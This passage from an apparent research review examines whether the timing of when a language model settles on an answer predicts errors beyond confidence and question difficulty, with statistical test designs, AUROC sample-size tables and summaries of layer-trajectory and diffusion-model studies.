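Feng and colleagues did the same for correctness and correlated the two adjusted values. Shorter traces were generally more accurate, and in all ten models, traces with a larger share of steps in abandoned attempts were less accurate. A model that abandons several attempts will usually settle late, so these results suggest that late settling could be a sign of lower accuracy even among traces for the same question. But they did not measure when the models settled on an answer, and a model may still settle near the end of a short trace.

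Their results also show how an average can hide a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no significant correlation across all the GPQA Diamond questions, but one appeared among those rated as hard graduate level.

Comparisons of this kind need many runs, because a question helps only if the model gets it right in some runs and wrong in others. If the model's chance of success is p, the probability of a mixed result in n runs is

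1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both right and wrong answers is 27% with 3 runs, 81% with 16 and 97% with 32. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used three runs for each of 86 questions. It predicted correctness from the first 20% of each response with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88, but for most questions the three runs were all right or all wrong. That left too little variation within questions to tell how much of the paper's success came from recognizing easy questions.

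### A test of what timing adds

A fair test would compare two predictions of whether an answer is wrong, one of which includes commitment time:

A: log-odds of an error = a + b·confidence + c·difficulty

B: log-odds of an error = a + b·confidence + c·difficulty + d·time

gain = AUROC of B − AUROC of A

Researchers would fit both formulas on some questions and calculate the gain on others. All runs of a question have to stay on the same side of that split, or the formulas could do well only because they were fitted to other runs of the same questions. Since early commitment may be a good sign on easy questions and a bad one on hard ones, formula B should also have a version in which the effect of time varies with difficulty. Formula A should allow for a curved relationship between confidence and errors. Otherwise, timing could seem informative when it is only correcting a poor fit.

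The commitment time for a wrong answer has to be measured against the model's own final answer. Dalton instead counts stable commitment from the first point after which every forced answer is correct, so a trace that settles on a wrong answer never gets a commitment time.

The test should use several rules for dating when the model settles, because the brief flips that Datta and colleagues counted can move the last switch a long way without any lasting change of answer. It should also measure time both in tokens and as a share of the trace, and include the length of the trace in both formulas. A model can settle at token 3,000 only if the trace is at least that long, so time in tokens may predict errors only because long traces are more often wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers a template. Its regressions comparing right and wrong traces adjust for the model,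 the individual question and the amount of text, and treat answers to the same question as related when calculating uncertainty.

The choice of difficulty measure depends on what the researchers want to know. Someone building a monitor needs a measure that is available before anyone knows the right answer, such as people's ratings or agreement between runs. The model's own failure rate is more useful for testing whether timing adds information beyond the model's general ability on a question. Kumaran used the share of correct answers in 20 runs of GPT-4o. This avoids basing the measure on the same answers it has to predict, but questions that mislead one model may not mislead another.

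Even a well-designed version would measure whether settling time helps predict errors, not whether it causes them. If settling too early makes a model both less confident and more often wrong, Formula A would already account for the low confidence. Adding settling time might then not improve the predictions, even though settling early was causing errors. To test for causation, researchers would have to change when the model settles on the same question, as Mehta and Datta tried to do with their instruction to commit to a strategy.

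### Studies that have run part of the test

Nobody seems to have run the whole test with commitment time. The correlations in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* don't account for final confidence, and Rathi's trajectory score requires the correct word. In the closest study, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) asked whether the path through the layers reveals errors that final confidence doesn't.

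In one study, researchers gave nine models five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded what each layer's MLP added to the residual stream. From these additions, they calculated eleven features, such as how early the running total points in its final direction. A simple classifier combined the features with the probability of the chosen option. The researchers scored it by dropping the least trusted answers one by one and averaging the error rate of the answers that remained. On held-out questions, the classifier did better than the option's probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where that probability predicted correctness poorly.

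The team also compared answers with similar confidence, and in nearly all confidence ranges the classifier still separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The layers therefore contain information about errors that the final probability does not, at least for models that answer without reasoning. But the study did not control for difficulty, and the classifier's features describe much more than timing. The classifier was also trained separately for each model and task, and in early tests on a dataset left out of training, it outperformed confidence only some of the time.

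The link between early alignment and correctness also varied within a single model. In one pair of Qwen2.5-14B answers, both with a confidence of about 0.97, the wrong answer pointed in its final direction in the first third of the layers and the right one did not. But on questions about document summaries, alignment around the middle layers made the same model's classifier more likely to predict that the answer was right. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but if the link reverses between tasks, that would explain why the classifier transfers poorly.

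Two studies of written reasoning also follow a whole trajectory. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses a probe's readings throughout the reasoning to predict errors in mathematics. Classifiers that used the trajectory beat a single reading in 38 of 49 tests on types of problem left out of training, but the advantage did not carry over to another dataset. The classifiers worked almost as well with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it, which suggests they may mainly detect hard questions.

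*STEP* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from the probability of each answer option after every reasoning step, and does so better than earlier methods. Its best version gives more weight to later steps. This fits the idea that how strongly a model favours its answer near the end predicts errors better than how early it first settled on that answer.

### What a null result can rule out

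If adding commitment time produced no gain, the result could mean that timing contains no further information, or that the study could not have detected it. Sample size is the easiest of these limits to calculate. With m wrong answers and n right ones, the standard error of an AUROC for a useless score is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12·m·n))

This gives the range in which 95% of results would fall if timing had no link with errors:

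| Wrong answers | Right answers | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 24 | 76 | 0.37–0.63 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.43–0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.48–0.52 |

The top row matches Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, which was far too small to reveal a modest link. The second row matches a test in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), which studies a model that works on many positions in a text at once. On school mathematics, the model's confidence when it fixed its tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.749, but the 95% interval of 0.602 to 0.879 is consistent with either a weak or a strong signal. The 100 answers came from only 20 prompts, each run five times, so they provide less information than 100 separate questions would.

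The gain from adding timing can be estimated more precisely than a single AUROC, because the formulas with and without timing are tested on the same answers. Researchers can resample the questions many times, recalculate the gain each time, and report the range. If that range ran from −0.01 to 0.01, it would rule out a gain of more than about 0.01 for the model, tasks and dating rule tested. Reporting only that the gain was "not significant" would rule out much less.

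Noise in the commitment times weakens any link. If reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same commitment times, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21. For equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that lowers the AUROC from about 0.67 to 0.62. Noise in the measure of difficulty can instead create a link. If a study divides questions only into easy and hard, the model will still tend to settle later and make more errors on the hardest questions in each group. Timing will then seem to add information beyond difficulty, when it only reflects differences in difficulty that the two groups miss.

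A null result is also weak evidence against a link if nearly all answers settle at the same point. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which fills in a whole response over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. On one set of questions, an average of 98.5% of the explanation was still unwritten when a right answer settled, compared with 97.1% for a wrong one (p = 0.68). On another set, the figures were 96.8% and 95.1% (p = 0.038). Right and wrong answers both settled so early that their timing could hardly differ.

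The choice of summary measure can also hide a link with difficulty. In the diffusion models studied in *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), the time at which answers settled had no significant link with difficulty on a set of competition problems. But the share of responses in which the answer came before the reasoning rose from 36.4% at the easiest level to 92.2% at the hardest. If early answers were a sign of easy questions, one would expect that share to fall.

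Finally, even if a study finds no link between timing and errors, timing could still help to detect planted answers, as it did in Shen and colleagues' experiment.
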